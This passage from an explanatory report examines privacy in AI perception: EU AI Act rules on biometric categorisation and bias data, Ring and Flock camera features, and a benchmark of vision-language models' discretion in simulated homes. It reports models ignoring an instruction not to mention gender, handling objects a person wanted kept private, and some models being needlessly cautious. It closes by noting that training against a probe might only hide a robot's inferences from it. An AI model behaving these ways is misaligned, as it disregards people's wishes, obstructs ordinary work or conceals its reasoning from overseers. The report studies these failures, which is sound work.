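The same act also uses restriction by permission. Section 1g lists 13 kinds of data that the keeper of an autonomous car must store, including the car's position, speed, the weather and commands sent from outside. The authority that monitors these cars may collect these data and the name and qualifications of the person supervising the car remotely, but nothing else under that power. No item on the list describes a pedestrian. This protects pedestrians' privacy, but an investigator with only these data couldn't find out whether a car treats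 some pedestrians worse than others.

### Categorising people under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their intended use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026. A biometric categorisation system is intended to assign people to categories using biometric data, such as measurements of their faces. Since February 2025 the Act has banned such systems from categorising individuals to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Categorisation by other sensitive or protected attributes is "high-risk", which brings duties on testing, documentation and oversight. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the postponement of those duties to 2 December 2027.

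The definition depends on purpose, so an encoder doesn't fall under the Act's ban merely because a probe could read ethnicity from its features. The ban would apply if an engineer attached a classifier that labelled each passer-by's ethnicity. It thus covers roughly the extraction of the attribute rather than its encoding, and a planner that responds to ethnicity without ever naming it seems to be permitted. The ban also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which should leave room for some audits.

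#### Sensitive data for finding bias

The original Article 10(5) exceptionally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new permission also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models, but it does not create a duty for these added groups to look for bias.

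The Commission proposed allowing such processing where it was "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked to keep the standard at "strictly necessary", as the National Law Review reported, and the final text uses that phrase.

Some of the conditions would be awkward for anyone auditing a perception module:

- The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not do the job. A carmaker would first have to explain why simulated pedestrians were not enough.
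- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. Li and colleagues could check skin-tone gaps in detection only because Wilson and colleagues had shared their labels.
- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. But a model can come to rely more on an attribute when engineers retrain it, as Sharma's did with age, so a test set is useful for as long as the model keeps changing.

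The permission may not cover driverless cars. The Act lists motor vehicles among products for which separate legislation sets the requirements. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in such products, and Article 4a isn't one of them. The July amendments moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, to the same list. Read literally, these provisions would require a carmaker to find a legal basis in the GDPR before labelling pedestrians' ethnicity. The same reading would exempt cars from the ban on biometric categorisation, so lawmakers probably didn't mean it so strictly.

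The largest gap in the detection studies is by age, which is easier to audit because it is not a special category. A company can label children in its test images without the permission that special categories require, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply. The barrier is higher for skin tone, religion and disability. That barrier also affects concept erasure, which needs labels for these traits.

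### Installed cameras with new software

Cameras already on walls and poles show how much a system can change without new hardware.

Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, announced a feature called Familiar Faces in September 2025 and released it in the United States that December. Until then, a Ring doorbell could report that a person was at the door. The new feature lets an owner name up to 50 people, and the app identifies which of them has arrived. At launch, Ring left the feature off by default and said it would delete unnamed faces after 30 days. It did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, where laws restrict the use of face data. Visitors whose faces are analysed have no say in whether the owner turns the feature on.

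A doorbell in Chicago has the same lens and sensor as one in New York, so the protection for visitors in Chicago came from a setting that the company chose because of a law. A sensor too coarse to record a face would have protected visitors in both cities.

Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates, mostly to police forces and neighbourhood groups in the United States. By 2025 it had added a free-text search called FreeForm, which lets an officer describe a vehicle, such as a pickup with a ladder on the back, instead of entering a plate. This is a clear example of capability creep, because nobody has to decide in advance what such a search can find. If the underlying model learned from captioned photographs, as CLIP did, it has probably also learned words for people's clothing and appearance, and the company has to block any queries it doesn't want to allow.

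Flock's main limits are on how its data is used. By default it deletes images after 30 days, and its software prompts officers to give a reason for each search and logs the searches. Many towns had joined Flock's network to solve local crimes, but in 2025 reporters obtained search logs showing that local police had run searches connected with immigration enforcement. The logs allowed reporters to discover these searches afterwards but had not prevented them.

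Ring's Search Party, also from late 2025, looks for lost dogs in footage from neighbours' outdoor cameras. Ring turned it on by default, although each owner decides whether to share a clip. The same footage could support a search for a person, so the restriction to pets is a product decision. A company can change any of these terms with an update, just as it added the features.

### Telling a robot to be discreet

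A household robot works among private things, so it can't avoid seeing them. Instead of restricting what it sees, its makers might rely on the model that controls it to respect people's wishes. But plain instructions don't always work. The model that described FairYield's scenes mentioned some pedestrians' gender although it was instructed not to.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* They tested 12 vision-language models in simulated homes, offices, restaurants and public places. In the part of the test closest to following instructions, a model watches a video in which someone puts an object away and explains why it should stay private. For example, one character doesn't want the children to see some pill bottles. Later another person, unaware of this, asks the robot to bring everything on the desk to a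 public filing cabinet. The model must then select every appropriate action from three options, one of which involves handling the private object.

| Model | Selected actions that respected the secret | Appropriate actions selected | Exactly the right pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 77% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5, without reasoning | 72% | 77% | 30% |
| Qwen 3.5, with reasoning | 69% | 85% | 18% |
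| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 87% | 15% |
| InternVL 3.5 (8 billion parameters) | 49% | 45% | 11% |
| Random choice | 67% | 57% | 14% |

A model that selects all three actions every time scores 67 per cent in the first column, so the scores near that level are not evidence of discretion. Gemini 3 Flash selected all three in more than half of the cases. Qwen 3.5 chose the right pair less often when it reasoned before answering, and Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning directs attention to the explicit command. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right pair 53 per cent of the time when it received the dialogue as text, so misheard speech doesn't explain the failures.

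Other tests measured separately how well models perceived sensitive objects and how well they judged what to do. Models often overlooked a sensitive document among up to 20 objects. With closer views they found most of the documents, but several also flagged harmless objects. When models had to choose the most suitable action for a social situation, none agreed with human raters more than 65 per cent of the time. Nine of ten models spoke to a resident while delivering water even when the resident was on a call, and some of the stronger models were too cautious, knocking before cleaning an empty office.

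The models in the experiment only overheard the person's wish, and a direct order to leave the pill bottles alone would probably work better. The answers were multiple-choice, no real robot acted on them, and newer models are now available. Still, people at home often mention a wish once and in passing, and the best model tested got the balance right about half the time.

Hiding the bottles from the robot's camera would not have solved the problem, since the robot has to recognise them to leave them where they are. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, make a broader case against fixed restrictions. A robot that sees a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen can infer diabetes, although someone deciding what to blur might have passed each item separately. They propose that the robot learn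 each person's boundaries from feedback and choose actions that maximise

*R*<sub>task</sub> − *λ* *C*<sub>privacy</sub>(*s*, *I*, *a*)

added up over time, with later steps counting for less. Here *R*<sub>task</sub> is the reward for doing the job and *λ* is the weight that this person gives to privacy. The cost *C*<sub>privacy</sub> depends on the situation *s*, the action *a* and the robot's own inference *I* about the person. Unlike the German rule, the formula penalises drawing a conclusion even if the robot never acts on it.

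The proposal includes no experiments, and a correction such as "That's private" comes only after the robot has intruded. People in the same home may also want different things, which Zhang and colleagues list as an open problem. Measuring *I* is a harder problem. It would require a probe to detect the robot's inferences, and training against that probe might only hide the inferences from it, as censoring mostly did with identity in Song and Shmatikov's networks.
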